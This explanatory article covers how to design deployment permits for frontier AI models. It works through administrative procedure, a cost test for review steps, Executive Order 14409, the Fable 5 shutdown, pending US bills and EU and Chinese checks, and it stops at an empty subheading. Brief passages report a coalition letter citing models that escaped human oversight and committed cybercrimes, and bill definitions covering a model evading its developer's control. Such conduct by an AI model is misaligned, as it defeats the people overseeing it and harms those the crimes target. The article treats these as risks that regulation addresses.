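# How to design AI deployment permits: completeness review, deadlines, public comment and objections

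## What a deployment permit does and how its procedure can fail

A deployment permit is official permission that a developer must obtain before releasing or using a high-risk AI system. In other fields it is called a licence or authorisation, and a company in the United States needs one to sell a new drug, build a hydroelectric dam or open a national bank. No US federal statute yet requires one for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, though governments review some of them in other ways. A permit law has to set a standard for how safe a system must be and a procedure that specifies what the developer files, who reads it, how long the agency has, who else may comment and who may challenge the result. The procedure matters because a strict standard does little if reviewers never see the relevant test results, and even a sensible standard does harm if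 a safe product waits years for approval.

A permit differs from other regulatory tools mainly in what happens when the government does nothing. A developer who needs a permit has to wait for a decision, while one who only has a duty to notify can release a product after telling the agency about it. Some permit systems also let a product through if the agency does nothing. In the 1940s, an application to sell a new drug in the United States took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless a federal administrator acted, according to *Section 9--Sanctions and Powers*, a chapter of the Attorney General's 1947 manual on administrative procedure. Lawyers call this deemed approval, which means permission that arises automatically when the agency misses its deadline.

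A general rule binds a whole class of developers. It might require them to test their models for a given hazard, and each developer then judges its own compliance until an inspector or a court disagrees. An auditor, often a private firm, checks that compliance, but a bad result does not by itself take a system out of use. Liability lets injured people sue after harm occurs, and the prospect of paying them gives the developer a reason to be careful beforehand. That reason weakens when the possible damage exceeds what the developer could pay, or when nobody can trace an injury to its source. Permits are most useful in those cases. However, they put every applicant through review, including those whose systems are harmless, and they require the agency to predict harm from a file before real use has produced much evidence.

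### From first contact to monitoring

Permit procedures vary widely between fields, but most follow roughly the same order. The developer usually talks to the agency before applying, to learn which tests the reviewers will expect. It then files an application, which for an AI system would plausibly describe the system, its intended uses, test results and planned safeguards. Agency staff begin with a completeness review, which checks that the application contains what the reviewers need, without judging its merits. Once the agency accepts the application, the review clock starts. This is the legally counted time from acceptance to the decision.

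Specialists then carry out a technical review, examining the evidence and sending the developer questions. The law may allow a clock stop, which pauses the deadline while the developer answers. The agency may then publish a draft decision, with its proposed conditions and reasons, and take written comments from anyone. After reading them, it grants the permit, with or without conditions, or refuses it. A competitor, a neighbour or a campaign group may lodge a third-party objection, which the agency or a court has to decide, and a stay may suspend the permit in the meantime. Once the system is in use, the agency monitors it through incident reports and inspections. If the developer makes a substantial modification, meaning a change large enough to need a new or amended permit, it must repeat the procedure in full or in a shorter form.

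Real procedures omit steps or combine them. *Fair Procedure in Informal Adjudication* (Asimow, 2023) describes how the Comptroller of the Currency, a US banking regulator, decides whether to charter a national bank. Officials study the business plan, the promoters' experience, the bank's capital and the community's needs. They invite public comments, hold an informal hearing if they think it necessary, and issue a short order that explains the decision only briefly. Florida's licensing statute puts more emphasis on notice. Its 2017 text, published by the Florida Senate, requires an agency to notify the applicant in writing that it intends to grant or deny a licence, or has already done so. The notice must give specific grounds, and anyone who has asked in writing for notice receives a copy.

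*Section 9--Sanctions and Powers* explains a federal provision that requires an agency to warn a permit holder in writing and allow a chance to comply before taking the permit away. The agency may skip the warning if the holder acted wilfully or if public health, interest or safety requires speed. The manual gives the example of a pilot whose licence the authorities suspend after a crash. Temporary permits do not carry this protection, so a legislature that expects to make some mistakes can make permits temporary at first, which makes them easier to withdraw.

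### Deciding one application and making a rule

US law sorts most binding agency action into rulemaking, which sets future standards for a class of people, and adjudication, which decides what a particular party may or must do. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies act, treats permitting as adjudication. Under its definitions, any permit, certificate or approval is a "license", licensing counts as an "order", and the process that produces an order is "adjudication" (National Archives, *Administrative Procedure Act*).

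Whether an agency's action counts as a rule or an individual decision determines how much procedure the agency owes outsiders. Before making a binding rule, an agency must normally go through notice and comment: it publishes the proposal, lets anyone respond in writing, and answers the significant points. It has no such general duty when it makes an individual decision. *Informal Administrative Adjudication* (Harrington and Sheffner, 2021) describes the requirements that apply instead. If a statute calls for a hearing "on the record", the agency must hold something close to a trial, with cross-examination, usually before an administrative law judge whom the agency cannot freely dismiss. Otherwise the decision counts as informal adjudication, and the APA requires little: the agency must let interested people appear before it so far as orderly business permits, finish within a reasonable time,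 and briefly state its grounds when it turns down a request.

The APA requires an agency to explain why it refused an application, but not why it approved one, so a bystander who worries about an approval may have to sue for an explanation. Courts review most final decisions and set aside those that are unreasonable or badly explained.

This seems backwards for decisions about dangerous products, but the reasons are partly practical. Asimow's examples of individual decisions range from a forest ranger assigning the last campsite to the approval of a new drug, and no single code would fit them all. There are also too many decisions to hold a trial for each. Harrington and Sheffner report that there were 1,931 federal administrative law judges in March 2017, 1,655 of them at the Social Security Administration. A 2018 study they cite found at least 10,831 other adjudicators, more than 7,000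 of them patent examiners. Another reason is historical. Emily Bremer's *The Rediscovered Stages of Agency Adjudication* (2022) argues that the APA treated informal inspections, examinations and conferences as a first stage that would settle the vast majority of cases, with hearings for the few that remained. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV* (1990), the Supreme Court held that judges may not add procedures that neither the Constitution nor any statute requires.

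The Constitution's guarantee of due process can entitle a person to a hearing when the government singles that person out. In 1908 the Supreme Court found that Denver had to hear the residents of one district before assessing a particular tax on them. In 1915 it found no such right when state boards raised the valuation of all taxable property in the city. Someone whom an approval affects only as a member of the public is more like the 1915 taxpayers, and so is less likely to have a constitutional right to a hearing.

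Approvals of drugs, dams, pipelines and power plants fit this scheme awkwardly. Asimow classes them as adjudication because they answer one party's application, but notes that their health, environmental and economic effects fall on the general public. A permit for a widely used AI model would be similar. If a legislature wants outsiders to see a draft, comment on it or object to it, it has to write those steps into the permit law. It also needs to specify whether it wants trial-type hearings. When a statute was unclear on this, courts used to defer to the agency's reasonable reading, but the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* puts that practice in doubt. The legislature needs to take the same care with deadlines. An early draft of the APA would have treated a licence as granted if the agency had neither decided nor set a hearing within 60 days, but Congress replaced that clause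 with "with reasonable dispatch".

### The three costs and a break-even test

An agency that issues permits can approve a system it should have refused or restricted (wrongful approval), refuse one whose benefits outweigh its risks (wrongful refusal), or take too long to decide. Delay does harm even when the final decision is right. People injured by an approved product can be identified, but those whom a refused product would have helped rarely find out. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore lean towards refusing or asking for one more study, which amounts to refusing for the time being.

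An added step often lowers one of these costs and raises another, so it helps to write the trade down. The step pays if

p × Δs × H > c × Δd

where p is the share of applications that are dangerous, Δs is the added chance of catching a dangerous one because of the step, and H is the harm avoided with each catch. On the other side, c is the cost of a day's delay and Δd is the number of days the step adds. Multiplying out the left side gives the harm that the step can expect to prevent per application. The right side gives what it costs per application. Every applicant pays for the delay, but only the dangerous share can yield a benefit, so a step needs either a fair number of dangerous applications or a very large H to justify itself.

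Δs covers only what the step adds, so a public comment that points out a flaw the technical reviewers have already found contributes nothing to it. Δd likewise covers only days added to the total. If outside experts read the file at the same time as agency staff and finish first, they add no days, and even a small chance of catching a problem is then worth having, apart from the cost of the experts' time. The share p can also change, because developers who expect a thorough review may repair or hold back their worst systems before applying. A step that works this way will look useless in the agency's records, because reviewers will catch very little.

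In this form the test leaves out wrongful refusals. A step that makes reviewers more suspicious will also stop some safe systems. If Δr is the added chance of refusing a safe system and B is the benefit lost with each such refusal, the right side grows by (1 − p) × Δr × B. For a step such as a second panel with veto power, this term could easily exceed the loss from delay.

The sign of c is also uncertain. If a new model is good at finding security flaws in software, a few weeks' delay may let defenders repair those flaws before attackers have the same tool. If that protection is large enough, c is negative, and the slower procedure is better when judged only by the effects of delay. But delay can also be dangerous if the system awaiting a permit is a safer replacement for what people use now. *The false choice between creating abundance and constraining autocracy* (Mechanick, 2026) describes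 a similar problem in land management, where wildfires break out while procedural requirements hold up prescribed burns, the fires that crews set deliberately to reduce fuel.

H is the hardest quantity to estimate, because there is no record to average for a harm that has never occurred, and one rare catastrophe can outweigh everything else in the sum. Officials can instead calculate the value of H at which the step breaks even, c × Δd ÷ (p × Δs), and ask whether the plausible harm is well above or well below it. This is easier than estimating H directly, although p and Δs will often be guesses too.

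### Whether procedure improves decisions

The case for procedure grew out of agency failures. Mechanick's companion essay, *The Hostile Turn in Administrative Procedure, and the Ad Hoc Exceptions*, recounts that by the 1960s US agencies had allowed the widespread use of dangerous pesticides, driven highways through city centres and tolerated frequent oil spills. Reformers concluded that industries had captured their regulators, meaning that agencies served the firms they were supposed to supervise. They expected that requiring agencies to publish proposals, hear outsiders and give reasons would weaken industry's influence and bring officials information they lacked. According to *Regulatory Pluralism*, many political scientists and legal scholars also regard procedures as the main way Congress monitors agencies.

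Asimow's report describes a case in which too little procedure may have caused harm. The US Department of Agriculture decides complaints of discrimination in its benefit programmes from a written file, without a hearing at which the complainant could cross-examine officials. In fiscal year 2022, one of its 82 decisions on the merits favoured the complainant. Asimow attributes this to the difficulty of proving discrimination without trial-type hearings, since the documents would not show that an official helped white applicants with their forms and neglected black ones. The figure suggests that a decision-maker who only reads a file will miss some kinds of fact, though it does not prove that the other 81 decisions were wrong.

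Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, makes the best-known attack on this way of thinking in *The Procedure Fetish* (Bagley, 2019). He grants that procedures bring benefits, but complains that lawyers take the benefits for granted and overlook how procedures affect an agency's ability to act. He describes choosing procedures as an "optimization problem" among efficiency, legal rights and public accountability, and writes that there is little good evidence about how most procedures affect the balance. He argues that procedures keep being added out of distrust of the state rather than on evidence, and that although no single one is especially objectionable, together they can stop an agency from acting.

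Bagley also argues that procedure can make capture worse. Everyone has the same right to comment and to sue, but using that right takes money and expertise. He cites a study of ninety rules on toxic air pollutants in which industry sent 81% of the comments and public interest groups sent 4%. By his own rough count, regulated firms or their trade associations brought 66 of the 106 reported challenges to federal rules in two Washington courts in 2015 and 2016, while public interest groups took part in 30. He also does not accept that procedure is what makes the public trust an agency. Jeffrey Pojanowski's review in Jotwell highlights Bagley's observation that the Federal Reserve and the Defense Department are among the most respected agencies and the least bound by procedure. This is weak evidence, since the public may respect a central bank and an army for reasons unrelated to procedure.

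Most of this evidence comes from rulemaking, and it doesn't all apply to permits in the same way. Extra steps protect the status quo. Delaying a safety rule benefits the industry it would regulate, whereas delaying a permit keeps a product off the market, which benefits rivals who already sell a similar one and anyone who opposes the product. Money still buys influence over the process, but the well-funded party may be the objector. Mechanick gives the example of offshore wind power, which lawsuits over trivial procedural faults stalled for more than a decade. The coalition behind those lawsuits included members of the Kennedy and Koch families.

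Bagley's argument has since spread well beyond law schools. The Niskanen Center lists the journalist Ezra Klein and the government reformer Jen Pahlka among the "abundance" liberals who have embraced it. Published replies have disputed his remedy more than his diagnosis. Kovacs (2019), in *Progressive Textualism in Administrative Law*, agreed with him and added that the APA itself determines which procedures bind agencies now. Following its short text would remove much of what judges have added to rulemaking. It would also leave permits under informal adjudication, the default, which requires few procedures and so does little to prevent wrongful approval.

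Mechanick goes further in defending procedure, arguing that it is a mistake to ask whether there is too much or too little because the value of each constraint depends on the others around it. Mechanick would keep the APA's core of reasoned decisions, public comment where the APA already requires it, and court review, but repeal later statutes that demand extra studies or rounds of public input. Some reformers would keep all the procedures but stop courts from enforcing them. Mechanick rejects this because it would disable the useful procedures along with the rest. The APA's core can also protect permit holders. When the Trump administration tried to halt a wind farm that was already 80% complete, a court blocked the order as arbitrary within a month.

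The two also differ on where the layers came from. Bagley gives much of the responsibility to judges, who from the 1970s read new duties into the APA. Mechanick blames Congress more, and above all the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, which requires a detailed statement of environmental effects before major federal actions. But that statute originally required only the views of other government bodies, and agencies added public comment themselves almost from the beginning. Keeping the list of steps short in a new permit law therefore doesn't guarantee that it will stay short.

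Mechanick's evidence is stronger on costs than on benefits. Building new highway lanes triggers the extra procedures, and its cost has risen much more than the price of labour and materials, while the cost of repaving old lanes has not. The comparison is useful, although new lanes and repaving differ in other ways too. The claim that the benefits are "tiny" is based largely on how rarely these statutes have stopped an abuse of presidential power. Neither that record nor the highway figures show whether environmental studies have led agencies to better decisions about roads or dams.

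### What counts as evidence

The most valuable evidence for a step in a permit procedure is fewer injuries, accidents or withdrawals among products that went through the step than among comparable products that did not. This evidence is hard to get because serious harms are rare, and because an agency that thinks a step is worthwhile will usually apply it to every applicant, leaving no comparison group.

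Evidence that a step changed decisions ranks below that. For instance, comments might lead an agency to refuse a permit, or an outside expert might prompt it to add a condition. This would show that the step had an effect, but not that the effect was good. One study that Bagley cites examined forty rules at four agencies and concluded that the agencies appeared to change final rules to suit only business commenters. Those comments affected the rules, but the changes may have left the public worse off.

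Figures on time and opinions about the process rank last. A count of days supplies only Δd in the break-even test, so a study showing that a step takes four months is no argument against the step until someone also estimates what it catches. Opinions mostly come from applicants, objectors and agency staff, who all have a stake in the answer. They are still worth reading for practical details that no outcome measure would reveal, such as which questions reviewers ask twice.

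## How governments review AI models before release

As of December 2026, the US government examines some frontier models before release under a voluntary scheme that President Trump created in June, but no statute requires a permit. Also in June, the government used export control law in a way that took two models offline for all users. Members of Congress have proposed replacing this arrangement with something closer to a permit. The European Union and China already require checks before certain AI systems reach the public, but neither designed those checks around the dangers of frontier models. These procedures differ most in whether a model can go on sale if its review is unfinished.

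### Voluntary review under Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, deals mainly with cybersecurity. Developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies use classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities to decide whether it is covered.

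The tests that determine whether a model is covered are classified, so a developer can't look up the threshold. A client alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), advises companies that they may have to ask the government whether their model is covered. State laws in California, New York and Illinois instead define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which a developer can count for itself. This compute threshold is easy to apply but only loosely related to danger. Measuring capability addresses the government's concerns more directly, but someone has to test each model to find out whether it needs further testing.

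The 30 days run before the release to trusted partners, so the government sees a model earlier than if they ran up to the public launch. If the agencies need longer, the order gives them no power to delay the release. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* says that the longer review was also voluntary, while The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* calls it mandatory. If The Next Web is right, making the review voluntary mattered more than shortening it by 60 days. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony for the draft on 21 May over concerns that it would weaken the American lead in AI.

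According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the signed order also provides that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize the creation of" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Officials therefore can't cite this section as their authority for a permit system, but the clause doesn't ban licensing or limit whatever powers they have under other laws.

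The agencies had until 1 August to write the detailed framework. They reportedly finished it in early August, but the administration declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not establish, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Outsiders therefore have no draft to comment on or decision to challenge. They would also find it hard to detect any improvement in the reviewers' work, because they cannot compare the models that were examined with those that were not.

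The newsletter *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* argues that the voluntary scheme can drift towards compulsion because the government helps choose the trusted partners, which makes participation commercially valuable. It also quotes an assessment that the main American developers will probably join to forestall stricter rules. But it acknowledges that the framework could become irrelevant if nothing forces companies to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if a major developer stays out, if the threshold is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks, and notes that the order came with no new money.

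### The June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so it shut the models down worldwide. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises the analysis of the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who argues that officials now have very broad control over frontier models, but that the law does not coherently set out when they may use it or what test they must apply.

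Export control law gives companies unusually weak procedural rights. The main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts actions under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the chapter on court review. A company that receives such a letter therefore lacks even the ordinary, limited right to a statement of reasons. Anthropic's customers later regained access, but Rozenshtein's complaint also applies to the restoration, because no published standard set out what Anthropic had to show to have access restored.

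Critics call the combined arrangement de facto licensing, meaning that developers have to act as if they needed permission although no law requires it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it the worst version of a licensing regime, "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". The article also suggested that the letter had more to do with the administration's long feud with Anthropic over military uses of its models than with fear of the models. This is a guess about motive, but it is hard to rule out without a published standard.

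The administration denies that it approves releases. The order's wording supports the denial, and one shutdown under a different law is not a system of approvals. Still, a developer who saw Anthropic's newest models shut down has good reason to cooperate with a voluntary review. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the June action affects companies' willingness to comply. The critics' evidence is limited to these incentives and one case. They have not produced a list of models that the government cleared or turned down, which would be very hard to do because the framework is unpublished.

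An actual licensing law could serve the developer better than this by naming the agency in charge, stating the test, setting a deadline and providing an appeal. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes that Congress define each agency's role by statute and have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, lead their evaluation. The order instead relies on intelligence and cyber-defence agencies and gives CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a supporting role. Others wanted to go to court, and Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes a commentator who asked who outside the laboratories would have standing to sue over the shutdown.

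### The bills before Congress

Three bills from late 2026 would write the government's power into law. Targeted News Service carried the announcements of two of them, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act on 3 December. The third is a revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, find that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would also leave stronger state laws in force.

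Only MONITOR creates a full permit system, in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government licenses to assess AI developers or models, would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right about current practice, MONITOR would mainly make refusals lawful, visible and open to argument.

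The SAFE draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release and before internal use. Testing before internal use matters because a model that helps to write its successor can do harm even if it is never released. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set limits and to maintain specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. They consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills, but object that most of it would not take effect for 18 months.

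The Secretary would receive emergency powers almost at once. Jacobs describes these in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) as targeted authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". During the 18 months, the government could therefore halt a model it found to be dangerous, but it would lack most of the routine testing that might reveal the danger. Co-sponsor Don Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking expert comments on the text. The third sponsor, Celeste Maloy, is a Republican, which makes SAFE the only one of these bills with formal support from both parties.

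The first version of FRONTIER, from July 2026, shows in more detail how a power to block can work without a permit. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*) and led it with Trahan. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes its tiers. Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later substantial modifications, is a frontier developer. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years are "large" and have more duties. Those above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending are "very large" and must retain an independent verification organisation to assess their risk controls continuously. The organisation judges whether those controls are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic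 risk.

The July bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in one incident of certain kinds, including help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons and the model's escape from its developer's control. An assessor who finds that such a risk is present or impending must refer the case to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary may then provisionally suspend or restrict the model for 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding. Every order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer can ask for a quick hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to a federal court in Washington.

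Under MONITOR's permit system, a developer has to wait while reviewers deliberate. The July FRONTIER bill lets the model be sold during the review, and sales can resume if reviewers let an order lapse. This protects developers from an idle or hostile agency. But because a release doesn't need approval, the public bears the risk that an understaffed agency will fail to stop a model it should have blocked.

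The July bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A letter like the one of 12 June would then be unlawful if it rested on those grounds, though the government might argue that it was controlling exports for another reason. The bill gives outsiders some information but little power over a decision, and only the developer gets the hearing. Developers would publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, large developers would also publish redacted audits, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and sue for penalties.

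The revised bill drops the July version's limits on state law, which would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk. Those limits were aimed at statutes such as California's SB 53. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revision, though Trahan says they are still talking. Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three December bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Like MONITOR, it relies on private verification organisations for testing.

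Congress had considered compulsory review before. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers above a computing threshold to submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). In September 2026, Senate negotiators worked on a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That draft would have overridden state AI laws, whereas all three December bills leave stronger state rules in place.

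### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

In 2023, OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful frontier models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Its 2026 blueprint for federal law is less strict. CAISI would evaluate models before release but could not block them, and a developer could go ahead if the deadline passed without a result. The Institute for Security and Technology's markup, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), concludes that the requirement would be only as binding as CAISI's capacity allows, because the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

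The institute also questions the plan's reliance on private assessors, a profession that would have to grow from almost nothing. It suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to examine. It finds liability the least clear part of the blueprint. Developers would remain liable for severe harms, without blanket immunity, but the blueprint states this as a single principle and leaves others to work out a usable standard. That standard matters a great deal because even an evaluator who cannot block a release can write a report that injured people later use in court, though there may be no report if the evaluator runs out of time.

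Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, which the company has promoted since June 2026, would let the government block a model. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill based on the framework. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which relays Politico's account, officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess the companies and their models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The companies could pay the evaluators, provided the fee did not depend on the findings.

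Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the first FRONTIER bill and wrote that it arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The two bills use nearly the same casualty and damage figures, so those probably do not explain the difference between them. The comparison with today is easier to explain, because export control law lets officials act on a vague standard, and any statute that confines them to imminent mass harm narrows that power. Whether this is a weakness depends on whether one worries more about a dangerous model or about a repeat of the June letter. After the criticism, Anthropic said that it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

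In the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. This wait would delay the model's use inside the company, which a permit for public release would not cover.

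### Checks in the European Union and China

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to undergo a conformity assessment before sale, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Whether a system needs an assessment depends on its intended use. The Act lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring and policing, and also covers AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself and signs a declaration. Some biometric systems, and many of the products, need a certificate from a notified body, an independent and often private assessor that a member state has designated.

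A notified body can refuse a certificate but must give detailed reasons, and the applicant must have a way to appeal. The EU AI Act sets no general deadline for the decision and requires no public comment period before it. However, providers register most high-risk systems for the listed uses in a public database, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the national authority. The Act treats an authority's silence as consent only in its rules on tests in real-world conditions. Under the original text, the high-risk duties applied from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest.

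The EU regulates frontier models separately and does not require approval before their release, although a narrow tool that scans faces may need an outside certificate first. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can later order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

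China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public, not to research or internal use. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The provider does much of the testing itself. Under a 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, it samples at least 1,000 test questions and shows that at least 90% of the answers are acceptable. Political content is prominent among the risks covered. Officials then review the file and may run their own tests.

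In practice, this step works much like a licence, because officials can withhold registration and a public service is not supposed to launch without it. The Chinese term for it means "filing", which wrongly suggests that a company merely informs the state. Older rules on algorithms give officials 30 working days to register a complete filing, but the Measures set no deadline for the fuller review of a generative model. The authorities publish lists of registered services, but they don't publish the test results or invite the public to object. China's experience shows that a state can review a large number of AI services before launch. It offers much less evidence about whether such review prevents catastrophic misuse, because the tests concentrate on what a chatbot says.

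### The case for and against approval

The simplest reason to review a model before release is that some releases can't be undone. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can keep a copy, and a later order can't retrieve those copies. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June, but attackers may have used it by then. Requiring a permit also gives developers a reason to produce evidence they might otherwise not collect, because they can't sell the model until the evidence satisfies someone outside the company.

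Recent incidents have strengthened this case politically. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen pointed to models that had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. They asked for binding government standards and for mandatory, independent evaluation before companies deploy models internally or externally. A permit would be one way to do this, but they did not insist on it, and a general rule backed by penalties would also meet their request.

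In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the US Food and Drug Administration, and Carson Ezell argue that drug-style approval regulation would suit frontier AI badly if applied simplistically. They define approval regulation as a system that requires a minimum of experiments and makes the licence depend on them. One difficulty is defining the product. A drug is a fixed compound with a stated use, whereas developers keep adjusting a model and customers connect it to new tools. Another difficulty is deep uncertainty, because no test measures a model's chance of causing a catastrophe the way a clinical trial measures the rate of a side effect.

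Carpenter and Ezell add that the risks of AI may spread from one place to another, and that several companies share the work of building and deploying a system, so a single applicant may control only part of what makes it dangerous. They expect that better tests, and experience with lighter forms of regulation, could remove some of these obstacles, so they don't conclude that approval is unworkable. Their argument is a case for building up the science of evaluation before relying on a licence. Supporters of the current bills doubt there is time for that.

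*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers as organisations, whatever models they build, which would avoid the problem of defining the product. Oversight would not need to restart with each new version, and it could cover work that never leads to a release. The first FRONTIER bill moves in this direction by basing its heavier duties on a company's revenue and spending. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests a voluntary alternative, in which private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers who opted in. Those developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. This would avoid queues at a government agency, but it would weaken the deterrent effect of liability, and a reckless company could stay out.

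Officials can also abuse the power to approve models, a worry that the June shutdown made concrete. In the United States, the Constitution may limit that power, because courts are suspicious of laws that require permission before speech. It's unsettled how much of a model or its output courts would treat as speech. If they applied their precedents on such laws, a permit law's survival would depend on its procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film licensing scheme and required that a censor act within a short fixed period, carry the burden of proof and leave the final decision to a court that rules promptly. The first FRONTIER bill comes closer to meeting these requirements than an open-ended review would, because its orders expire and it puts the burden on the Secretary.

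The table compares the procedures and proposals. A dash marks a point that the accounts discussed above leave open.

| Procedure | What triggers review | Who tests | Time limit and what follows | Can the state refuse? | What is published | Who may object or appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (in force) | Cyber capability above a classified threshold; developer volunteers | NSA and other federal agencies | Up to 30 days; developer may then proceed | Not under the order | Framework unpublished | No procedure in the order |
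| MONITOR Act (bill) | Release of an advanced model | Private verification organisations | No release until approval | Yes | – | – |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Internal or external deployment | Government evaluators inside companies | Most measures start after 18 months | Yes | – | – |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Ongoing, for very large developers; orders need an imminent catastrophic risk | Private verification organisations | Orders lapse after 45 or 90 days; model may return | Can suspend or restrict | Model reports and redacted audits | Developer: hearing, then federal court |
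| FRONTIER Act, revised version | – | Private verification organisations | – | Can block dangerous models | – | – |
| OpenAI blueprint | Release of a frontier model | CAISI and private assessors | Developer may release when the deadline passes | No | – | – |
| Anthropic draft bill | Periodic evaluation of developers and models | Private evaluators registered with Commerce | Evaluators report imminent risk within 72 hours | Yes, for imminent mass harm | – | – |
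| EU conformity assessment | High-risk use or product | Provider, or a notified body in some cases | No general deadline; no sale until complete | Notified body can refuse a certificate | Public database of most listed uses | Applicant can appeal; anyone can complain |
| China's generative AI filing | Public service able to influence opinion | Provider, then officials | No deadline in the Measures; launch waits for registration | Yes, in practice | List of registered services | No public objection stage |

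## Completeness review: deciding when an application is ready

A permit agency publishes a list of required contents so that applicants know what to submit and reviewers don't spend time on unfinished applications. Staff have a short period to check each application against the list and either accept it for review or return it with written reasons. The review period usually starts at acceptance, so the official who decides that an application is complete also decides when the agency's own deadline begins to run.

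### How agencies screen applications

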